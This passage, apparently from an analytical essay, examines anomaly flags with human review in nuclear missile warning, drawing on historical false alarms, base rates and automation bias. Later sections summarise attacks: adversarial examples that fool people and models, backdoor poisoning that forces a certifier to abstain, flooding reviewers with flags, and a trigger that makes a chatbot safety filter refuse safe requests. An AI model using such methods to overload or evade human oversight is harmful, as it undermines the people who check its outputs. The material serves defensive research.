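Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. Forden and colleagues infer that the leaders were reassured because the satellites showed no launches from American missile fields. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this and cites evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

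The radar had detected a real rocket, and a detector that measured speed, height and the separation of stages would have matched it closely to a Trident and raised no flag. It might have done better if it had also used the estimated launch point, since the Black Brant was much larger than any rocket previously fired from Andøya. But a real Trident fired from a submarine off Norway could also have come from a place with no such launches on record, and been flagged for the same reason.

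The missing information was outside the sensor data. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. A current list of announced launches on their screens would have helped them more than a suspicion score, but they would still have had to make the harder judgement of whether an announced launch was the one on the radar.

### When the real attack is unfamiliar

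On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates practising with a radar on Hawaii detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, later said it was the largest group he had ever seen on the screen. He tested the equipment, found no fault and passed on the report, but headquarters told the pair that the aircraft were friendly bombers. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by a naval officer and a nuclear scientist, argues that people caught off guard tend to take their surprise as evidence that the warning system has failed.

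A mass nuclear attack would be much further from anything on file, but a conformal p-value would not necessarily show it. The p-value compares a new input's score with the scores of stored ordinary inputs, so every score above all the stored ones gets the same p-value. Suppose a detector scores each day by the number of missiles launched, and its ten-year archive of 3,650 days has no day with more than four launches. Any day with five or more gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/3,651. That includes the five false launches of 1983, the 200 missiles displayed in 1979 and a real attack with 400. The detector would correctly flag all three as unprecedented, but a crew could not tell from the p-value which one was real.

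A detector that scores each track separately has a different problem. Warning satellites have recorded many test launches and, according to Forden, every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. So a missile of a known type on a normal course would look familiar, even if it were the first of hundreds, and the detector would rightly leave it to the classifier. The detector would be more likely to flag a new type of missile, or a known type on an unusual course.

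That nearly happened with a real launch on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The launches were not unusual. But *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and senior officers had to confer. A detector might well have flagged that track even though the object was a real missile. GAO expected such errors to recur because no system can cover every exception.

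### What a flag should make people do

If crews treat flagged inputs as probably false, the detector must flag false alarms more often than real attacks. Suppose one missile warning in 1,000 is real and the detector flags 30% of the false ones. The table shows how the chance of a real attack changes with the share of real attacks the detector flags.

| Share of real attacks flagged | Chance of attack after a flag | Chance of attack without a flag |
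|---|---|---|
| 90%, because attacks are unfamiliar | 1 in 334 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 30%, the same as false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10%, because attacks look familiar | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 780 |

With the figures in the top row, a flag makes an attack three times as likely, so a crew that discounts flagged warnings is treating evidence for an attack as evidence against one. Discounting makes sense only with figures like those in the bottom row. Nobody can measure which row applies, because there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks to run through the detector.

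Discounting is also dangerous in a crisis, when errors and real launches may occur together. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion among the command posts in June 1980 even after the posts had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. If a flag on one message leads a crew to distrust the whole system for the next half hour, an attack during that time would get less attention than usual.

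If a flag is treated as a reason to wait, reviewers don't have to guess which row applies. The four alarms suggest that six to ten minutes is often enough to judge an alarm, and a land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched missile leaves much less time. Forden and colleagues estimated in 2000 that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them, and that an attack from the Pacific might come with no warning.

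Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning also means missing more attacks. If satellites detect 95% of attacks and radars detect 90%, and their failures are independent, at least one of them will detect 99.5% of attacks, but both will detect only 85.5%. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this effect in the sensors that look for nuclear explosions, where requiring several to agree made the system less likely to report a real event. Dropping a flagged warning unless radar confirms it would work worst against low-flying missiles, which the radar may never pick up. It would be safer to keep the warning open and tell the crew that one sensor is in doubt.

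How much a delay matters depends partly on a country's plans. Podvig explains that Soviet procedure let leaders issue a preliminary command that prepared the system to transmit a launch order, then wait until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack. Under that procedure, spending a few more minutes on a flagged alarm would have mattered little. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has included reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, though Podvig doubts that the basic procedure has changed. Wright argues that the United States could also wait, because its submarines would survive an attack that destroyed every land-based missile. The minutes would matter more to planners who want the option of firing those missiles before they are hit.

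If a flagged warning is escalated, people act on it. In June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and tell everyone there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was routine for such a conference, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a secret message calling the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". If an adversary notices crews starting engines because of a flag, it may raise its own alert.

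The damage is smaller if a flag brings in people without setting off any military measures. Strategic Air Command moved towards this after June 1980. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but was now to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first, under most conditions. A flag could prompt the same comparison, which would have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. In 1983, though, it would only have sent Petrov back to the satellite picture he had already checked.

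### Simulated attacks as training data

Engineers could try to move the detector into the bottom row of the table by training it on simulated attacks, so that a real one would look familiar. But simulations realistic enough to do this would also make exercises look familiar. The detector would then fail to flag the 1979 test data at any level, from a single track to the whole raid.

A similar mix-up happened in January 1978, when the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling the command posts above. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Podvig reports that the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. Engineers who train a detector on simulated attacks therefore need another way to recognise simulations, such as having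 the test computer label all its data so that the live system rejects it.

Simulated attacks also reflect their designers' beliefs about how a war would start. Soviet officers had repeatedly told Petrov to expect a massive strike. A detector trained on simulations of that strike would have flagged five missiles as unlike an attack, which happened to be correct in 1983. It would have flagged a real attack the same way if the enemy had opened with a few missiles to blind the radars, as the Norwegian rocket seemed to threaten in 1995. Training on a wider range of attacks would help, but more false alarms would then resemble an attack in the training data.

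The physics of the simulation may also be wrong. Rainey and colleagues calibrated a radar detector on simulated images, and it flagged real ones far more often than intended. If simulated launches differ from real ones by as much, a missile-warning detector could flag a good share of the missiles in a real attack, even if the simulation had included their type. The designers would learn this only from real launches, which happen one or a few at a time in peacetime.

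### Does novelty rule machine learning out?

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, thinks the missing data are a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. In a January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports, he said that thankfully there is no training set for nuclear war, and that AI systems fail on situations outside their training data, while people can adapt. He worried most about a system that predicts well in peacetime, leading people to stop thinking for themselves, and then goes wrong in a crisis.

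His opponent, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that software should classify objects and work out flight paths if it can do so faster than people, because a leader has at most half an hour to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, partly agrees with both. She thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time, but a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one.

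Neither debater discussed a separate detector. The closest thing to an argument for one is the Software Engineering Institute's proposal to pass unusual patterns to analysts, which starts from a premise similar to Scharre's and concludes that software should flag what is new. A detector does not need examples of nuclear war to flag an input as unlike its existing data. Mineiro's faster sorting is then compatible with Scharre's distrust of it, if software handles the familiar tracks and people review the rest.

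For that to work, the detector has to detect what is new. In the tests on photographs, even the best untuned detectors missed most of the unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones. A crew might take the absence of a flag as clearance, which is the false confidence Scharre described. That confidence would be justified in the top row of the table. In the bottom row, an unflagged warning is more likely to be a real attack than a flagged one.

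For human review to help, people also have to be better than software at judging novel inputs, and the four alarms are weaker evidence for this than they seem. All four were false, so a crew that dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time, as the actual crews were, though they often reasoned well. *Bolt Out of the Blue* recommends exercises that come without notice and depart from the script, including simulated surprise strikes combined with deceptive information and cyberattacks. These exercises could show how often crews dismiss an attack unlike any they have trained for, and whether a flag makes them more or less likely to do so.

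## How many flags would operators receive, and what could they do with them in time?

The Space Force's figure is about 6,500 potential missile events a month. If a detector scored all of them and flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, a common rate in the laboratory tests, the crew would receive roughly 3,900 false flags a year, or about eleven a day. If one adversarial input also arrived each year and the detector had a 0.9 probability of catching it, about 1 flag in 4,300 would be genuine. A stricter threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary events would produce about 78 false flags a year, and about 1 flag in 88 would be genuine if the probability of catching the adversarial input stayed at 0.9.

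| False positive rate | False flags a month | False flags a year | Genuine flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 325 | 3,900 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 1% | 65 | 780 | 1 in 870 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 78 | 1 in 88 |
| 0.01% | 0.65 | 7.8 | 1 in 10 |

The lower rows are too optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer adversarial inputs. If the detector caught only 20% of them at a 0.1% false positive rate, about 1 flag in 390 would be genuine and four attacks in five would raise no flag. The rate of one attack a year is also a guess. With one attack a decade and a 90% detection rate, 1 flag in 43,000 would be genuine at the 5% threshold and 1 in 870 at the 0.1% threshold. Flight tests of new foreign missiles would raise the share of genuine flags. At one attack a year, two correct flags a year on unfamiliar missile types would raise it from 1 in 88 to about 1 in 28 at the 0.1% threshold.

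Reviewing so many false flags can still be worthwhile. The earlier example treated a missed missile as being as bad as 1,000 reviews and assumed that half of all manipulated tracks were missiles. Under those assumptions, about 1 in 175 tracks flagged at the 0.1% threshold would be a disguised missile, so hiding a flagged track from operators would do 5.7 times as much harm, on average, as reviewing it. At the 5% threshold, hiding a track would do only about 0.12 times as much harm as reviewing it, so review would be worthwhile only if a miss were as bad as more than about 8,700 reviews. Many people would say that a missed nuclear attack is far worse than that.

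Operators would have enough working hours to review the flags, but they would rarely see a genuine one. At five minutes each, 325 flags a month would take 27 hours, spread over every shift. If five crews share the shifts, each crew would handle 780 false flags a year and see a genuine one about every five and a half years, so many officers would finish a posting without seeing one.

Engineers could shorten the list of flags by running the detector only on the tracks that False Track Reduction leaves on the screen. If it removed 80% of tracks, about 1,300 would remain each month, and the 5% threshold would flag 65 of them. However, the detector would then never score a disguised launch that the classifier had already removed.

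### The base-rate effect

Genuine flags would be a small share of the total mostly because attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) analyzes the same problem for software that detects intruders on computer networks. He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. Ignoring the disease's rarity and guessing 99% is the base-rate fallacy.

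Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If A is an adversarial input and F is a flag,

P(A | F) = P(F | A) · P(A) / [P(F | A) · P(A) + P(F | not A) · P(not A)].

For missile warning, P(A) is one track out of the 78,000 that arrive in a year. With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the formula gives the 1 in 4,300 above.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detection rate of 70% lowers that share to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. The share of real alarms depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate.

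Missile warning needs nearly the same precision. For half of all flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 87,000. To get the conformal guarantee at that rate, engineers would need roughly 87,000 ordinary tracks for calibration, or more than thirteen months of data.

Because attacks are so rare, the absence of a flag also looks more informative than it is. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 77,999 of the 78,000 tracks in a year with one attack. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), an essay by a US Navy officer and three researchers, argues that operators come to overrate a warning system because it correctly reports "no attack" day after day, and they take that record as evidence that it would recognise an attack.

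### When almost every flag is false

Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if few were real, but he had no measurements and did not specify what share of false alarms an officer would tolerate. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested people on tasks with the same long watches, rare signals and unreliable alarms.

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, ran the classic experiment, prompted by wartime concern about radar operators who missed targets late in a watch. Observers watched a pointer that moved one small step a second around a blank dial, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Genuine flags are much rarer than these jumps, but the software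 announces each one, so the crew doesn't have to spot it. The risk is instead that the crew won't examine the flagged track carefully enough.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested that step more directly in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Observers searched for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who expect to find nothing tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a find.

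Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed part of this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They found that people missed many rare targets because they pressed the usual "nothing here" key too fast, and that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people still failed to see some kinds of rare target even then. Both kinds of error are a problem for a crew under time pressure, which may not be able to take back a hasty dismissal.

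In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested whether people respond to alarms at all by sounding them while 138 students worked on a demanding main task. Depending on the student's group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine students in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, and most of the rest responded to all of them or to none. If warning crews behaved the same way, they would take seriously about one flag in 88 at the stricter threshold and hardly any at the looser one. That is a long extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment faced alarms that were true less than a quarter of the time, and students lose nothing by ignoring a laboratory alarm. Military crews also follow checklists, although an officer can carry out a required check without expecting to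 find anything.

### Trusting the machine too much

Crews can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the software. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide it into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong instructions.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a simple flight simulation in which students tracked a target while watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. These students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. When the aid failed to mention an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two-thirds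 of the time.

The first result supports the worry that crews would treat an unflagged track as cleared, and they might examine it less carefully than if they had no detector. The second result is relevant when the classifier is confidently wrong. If a track is labelled "harmless" but also flagged, the crew has two conflicting machine outputs, and may follow the label simply because it tells them what to do next.

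Steady performance seems to encourage this kind of trust. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. People noticed 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it switched between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. For a warning centre, these results suggest giving flagged tracks to somebody with nothing else to do, and that a detector with a dependable record would get the least scrutiny.

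Trust in AI advice varies with how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public rather than warning crews, but a short course on the new software might give operators only enough knowledge to trust it too much.

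### Altered inputs can sway people too

Passing an adversarial input to a person helps only if the alteration does not also mislead the person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool a group of neural networks, then showed each one to people for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a scrambled pattern. People chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and the alterations moved their answers towards the wrong label the attack had targeted. The same alterations had much less effect when turned upside down before being added to the photographs, so the loss of accuracy did not come from visual noise alone.

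Errors are unsurprising when people have only a fraction of a second to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They showed people pairs of altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither picture contained one. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a 255-step scale. The effect was small and would not have led anyone to mistake a vase for a cat.

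For missile warning, the result is a reason for caution about borderline cases. An officer deciding whether an odd brightness curve resembles a motor is making a forced choice on weak evidence, the condition in which small alterations mattered. Nobody seems to have tested this on infrared tracks. In any case, a crew that looks only at the curve is judging data that the attacker has shaped. It has a better chance of judging correctly if the flag directs it to information that the attacker has not touched, such as a radar report.

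### The false report about a Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a case, reported by CNN in September 2026, in which people acted on a wrong machine output. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

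An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which went out within the military. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

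People caught the mistake, but only after the analyst, whoever circulated the report and the commanders who first acted on it had all missed it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, as saying that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

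The familiar format apparently helped the error spread, because nothing on the page marked the conclusion as a machine's guess. A flag on a missile track could be lost in the same way. The crew at Buckley might see the flag, check the track, and release a report that gives the missile's heading and launch point but leaves out the flag. Officers further up would then read an ordinary warning, so the flag has to be sent with the track to be of any use to them.

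The episode differs from missile warning in important ways. Nobody had altered the data to deceive the chatbot, and no detector scored its answer. The most relevant difference is that a ship moves slowly enough for somebody to reopen the file after the aircraft have taken off, while a missile may land before anyone thinks to do so. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Keating notes that CNN's account leaves unclear exactly how officials discovered the error. CNN's sources also described comparable earlier errors and said that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

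### The minutes available

American planners have long wanted the president to be able to launch the land-based missiles after a warning but before enemy warheads hit them, an option called launch under attack. Falcone and colleagues describe how planners divided the half hour. Launching the missiles takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for satellite and radar detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the decision.

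A submarine near the coast can fire from much closer. Hart and Goldwater's public report gives no flight time for submarine-launched missiles, but common estimates are 10 to 15 minutes. The table uses 12 minutes as an example, with an assumed six minutes for crews to settle a flagged warning, about as long as officers took to reject the false attack warning of 1979.

| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
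|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time needed to launch in reply | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for detection, assessment and decision | 25 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Left if a flag takes six minutes to settle | 19 minutes | 1 minute |

A flag uses up about a quarter of the available time against a land-based missile, and could use up nearly all of it against a submarine-launched one. In 1980, engineers allowed for the short time available by sending sensor data by two routes. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles fed their data straight to all four major command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis. Data from the other sensors went to NORAD first. A detector that ran only in NORAD's computer would therefore have left the direct feeds unflagged, and officers would have seen the same missile flagged on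 one display but not on the other.

The missile's burn time sets another deadline, because infrared satellites can detect little once the motor burns out, three to five minutes after launch. A crew that opens a flagged track within two minutes can watch further scans to see whether the object keeps climbing and speeding up. Ten minutes later, the crew would have only the recorded curve and any radar reports. A flag that waits in a queue therefore loses much of its value, even if the missile is still twenty minutes from its target.

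Queues would be rare on an ordinary day. At 325 flags a month, the chance that another flag arrives during a six-minute review is about 4%. At the 0.1% threshold, that chance is about 0.1%. Both figures hold only if flags arrive independently, which they would not during a solar glare season, a satellite fault or an attack.

In the first minutes a crew can usefully do only a few things with a flag. It can look at the raw sensor reading, check the sun's angle and the health of the satellite, see whether another satellite has the object in view, and phone the radar site that should detect it next. Much of this depends on the display. Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who used to check each warning against the raw data but no longer can, because new machine-learning tools have made the data inaccessible. The sergeant has less than two minutes to report.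 Designers of real systems also have to decide whether operators can see the raw data.

Falcone and colleagues would rather relieve the time pressure than speed up the checks. They support "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. Unless cancelled, the strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact. Operators could then report a flagged warning and go on checking it. The authors concede that an attacker might fake a warning across several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that other channels would still work, since no warheads would have landed. How reassuring this is depends on how good the attacker is at cutting communications.

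### Thousands of conferences a year

Warning officers have regularly handled ambiguous events in the past. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the 1980s routine. When sensors detected a launch, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a missile display conference with NORAD and Strategic Air Command. The director then quickly told everyone whether the launch threatened North America. NORAD released these counts for 1977 to 1984.

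| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |

Over the eight years, officers held 20,784 routine conferences and 1,152 on possible threats. The second kind averaged nearly three a week. In 1980 officers held 3,815 routine conferences, almost as many as the 3,900 false flags a year that a detector with a 5% false positive rate would produce. The military has therefore coped with that many interruptions, each involving several command posts rather than one crew.

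Officers held 147 display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, and only four events went further, to threat assessment conferences. According to Hart and Goldwater, the first came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch with a predicted point of impact. The radar had detected a real object, but its software misclassified it. A detector that compared the track with past launches might have flagged it, though it would have needed to recognise a decaying orbit to give a reason.

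The record is weaker evidence for human review than its size suggests. As with the four false alarms, no real attack tested the officers' judgement. The conferences also gave crews far more practice with real signals than flags would. Many followed actual launches, which the Soviet Union carried out often, so officers regularly saw what a missile looks like on their screens. A crew reviewing flags for disguised missiles would never have seen one before.

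### Training and display design

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) trained people by telling them about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. The training reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong instructions from the machine, but not omission errors, in which they miss problems the machine doesn't mention. Such training might help an officer resist a confident "harmless" label on a flagged track, but would do little for an unflagged one. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, which is a warning for missile crews, where designers often count a second person as a second check.

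Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried changing the display instead. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They relied on wrong advice less than people who saw the advice at once with an explanation, but they also liked these designs least. A warning display could show the raw track first and the classifier's label a few seconds later, so that the operator forms a view first. The delay is acceptable with one flag every two hours, but it would add up if many arrived together. Operators who dislike a design may also find ways around it.

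NORAD's own repairs after June 1980 followed a similar logic. Until then, its staff had no display of what their computers were sending to other command posts, so they could not see the false message when Strategic Air Command phoned about incoming missiles. NORAD added such a display, and an alarm that sounds when a message reporting missiles goes out. It also changed its line-test messages to report only the state of the line, with no space for a number of missiles. These changes gave staff the information they needed to find a contradiction and made one kind of error harder to produce, without requiring people to be more alert.

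The most direct remedy for the rarity of genuine flags is to show operators more of them. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people's standards for reporting a target from slipping when they went back to searching pictures with few. Airport security uses a related method: it inserts images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Warning crews could review simulated disguised launches in the same way, perhaps several a week, and supervisors would learn how many they catch.

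This is dangerous in missile warning, where simulated missiles on the live display caused the alarm of 1979. Crews could practise on a separate system, but then they would know they were in an exercise. If simulated tracks went into the live stream, their labels would have to be hidden from the crew, and somebody would have to make sure that a real missile could never be labelled as simulated.

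## Could an attacker flood operators with flags on purpose?

The attackers described so far try to avoid flags, but others might want to trigger as many as possible. A forced abstention attack makes the system refuse to label inputs, either to overload the people who review them or to make the classifier useless.

Flooding operators with flags is easier than disguising a missile, which requires fooling both the classifier and the detector. The attacker only has to push the suspicion score above the threshold, s(x′) > τ, and doesn't need a missile to do it. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised missiles, but it also makes flooding easier because less unusual tracks can raise flags.

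An attacker might flood operators with flags to hide a real launch among them, so that the crew reaches it too late. The attacker might also want to discredit the warning system, so that leaders doubt a true report, or to teach the crew that flags are a nuisance, until somebody raises the threshold or switches the detector off. Hiding a launch takes many flags within a few minutes, but an attacker could pursue the other two aims with a few flags at a time over months.

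Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that attackers can target human review itself. They analyze human oversight as a security team would analyze software, using a standard checklist of threats that includes denial of service. They say that reviewers need to understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and have the right motives. A flood of flags doesn't remove the crew's formal power to intervene, but it undermines the other requirements, since fatigue weakens people's control over their actions and bad working conditions reduce their motivation.

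### False alarms on demand in computer networks

Computer security researchers studied this problem about 25 years ago. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) examined Snort, a program that compares each packet of network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. They wrote a tool that produced packets matching almost every pattern on the list, so it could set off several hundred different alarms without carrying out any attacks. Another tool of the time, Stick, could send 450 imitation attacks from random addresses within two seconds.

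Patton and colleagues described uses for such false alarms that match all three aims. An attacker can use them to hide a real attack or to make all of the detector's evidence look worthless. In what they call target conditioning, the attacker repeats a harmless activity until the administrator investigates it and marks it as a false positive, then uses the same activity for a real attack. They add that an attacker can forge the source of an alarm so that one party seems to be attacking another, or feed false data to a detector that is still learning what normal traffic looks like.

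They worried less about Stick than about quieter methods, because competent administrators would recognise a sudden flood. Conditioning is also the harder problem for missile warning, because a crew that has cleared the same odd kind of track thirty times has good reason to clear the next one.

Patton and colleagues' main proposed remedy was to check each alarm's context. A real network connection opens with an exchange of three packets, so a lone packet without that exchange is probably a fake. The detector can also check whether a packet that should have come from inside the network really did. A warning system could check whether a flagged object climbs and speeds up over several scans, as anything with a rocket motor must. Patton and colleagues tested their attack on only one version of the detector, Snort, and did not test the remedies.

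### Forcing a machine-learning system to abstain

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies a system much like detect-and-defer. A program called a certifier tries to prove that no change to an input, up to a chosen size, could change the classifier's label. The system uses the label if the proof succeeds; otherwise it abstains and a fallback takes over.

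The researchers attacked the system by adding 1% more pictures to its training data, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label. Because the labels were random, the classifier could not learn a consistent answer for pictures with the square. Its scores for the different classes stayed close together, so the certifier could seldom certify its predictions. In one test on handwritten digits, the share of digits with a square that could be certified was 88.3% with clean training data and 3.5% with poisoned data. The share barely changed for digits without the square, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

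The largest reported drop, 95 percentage points, came from a stronger attacker who controlled the whole training process, as a supplier of finished models would. That classifier still labelled 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, but the certifier could not certify any of them at the largest alteration tested. On traffic-sign images, poisoning 1% of the data cut the certified share from 83% to 41%, even for a classifier trained to be easy to certify.

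The cost of such an attack falls on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of handling an input as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. They note that a machine takes milliseconds to label an input and a person takes at least seconds, so the second term dominates as soon as a is more than tiny. If the machine's label costs 1 unit and a human review costs 1,000, the average cost is 51 units when the system abstains on 5% of inputs and 961 when it abstains on 96%.

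An outsider would struggle to add labelled examples to the Space Force's archive. Someone who works on the archive or supplies the model could do it without much difficulty, but would still have to make the trigger appear in later tracks.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked a rejector that sends each input either to a model or to one of several experts. They altered inputs slightly to make it choose badly, assuming that the changes did not affect the experts' own answers. On CIFAR-100, with three simulated experts, the system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when they steered pictures towards the weakest expert. They warn that an attacker could also overload an expert this way, but they measured accuracy, not workload. Against a warning system, the same technique could send the crew tracks they don't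 need to see or withhold ones they do.

The filters that screen requests to chatbots have the same weakness. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) got one such filter to reject over 97% of safe requests by adding about 30 innocent-looking characters.

The clearest measurement comes from factory and aircraft maintenance. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects a system in which a neural network estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles an engine has left, and a language model then decides whether to order maintenance. An attacker who slightly alters the readings can make a healthy engine seem about to fail, or a failing one seem healthy.

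ConfGuard checks each estimate against a physical fact. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. Leaving out a check for estimates near zero and an allowance for engines at the top of the scale, the suspicion score is

s = |f − A|,

where f is the new estimate and A is the median of the last 30 accepted estimates, each carried forward to the present. Suppose the accepted estimates imply that an engine now has 70 cycles left, and a new reading gives 35. The score is 35. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, ConfGuard abstains and passes the decision to a human planner.

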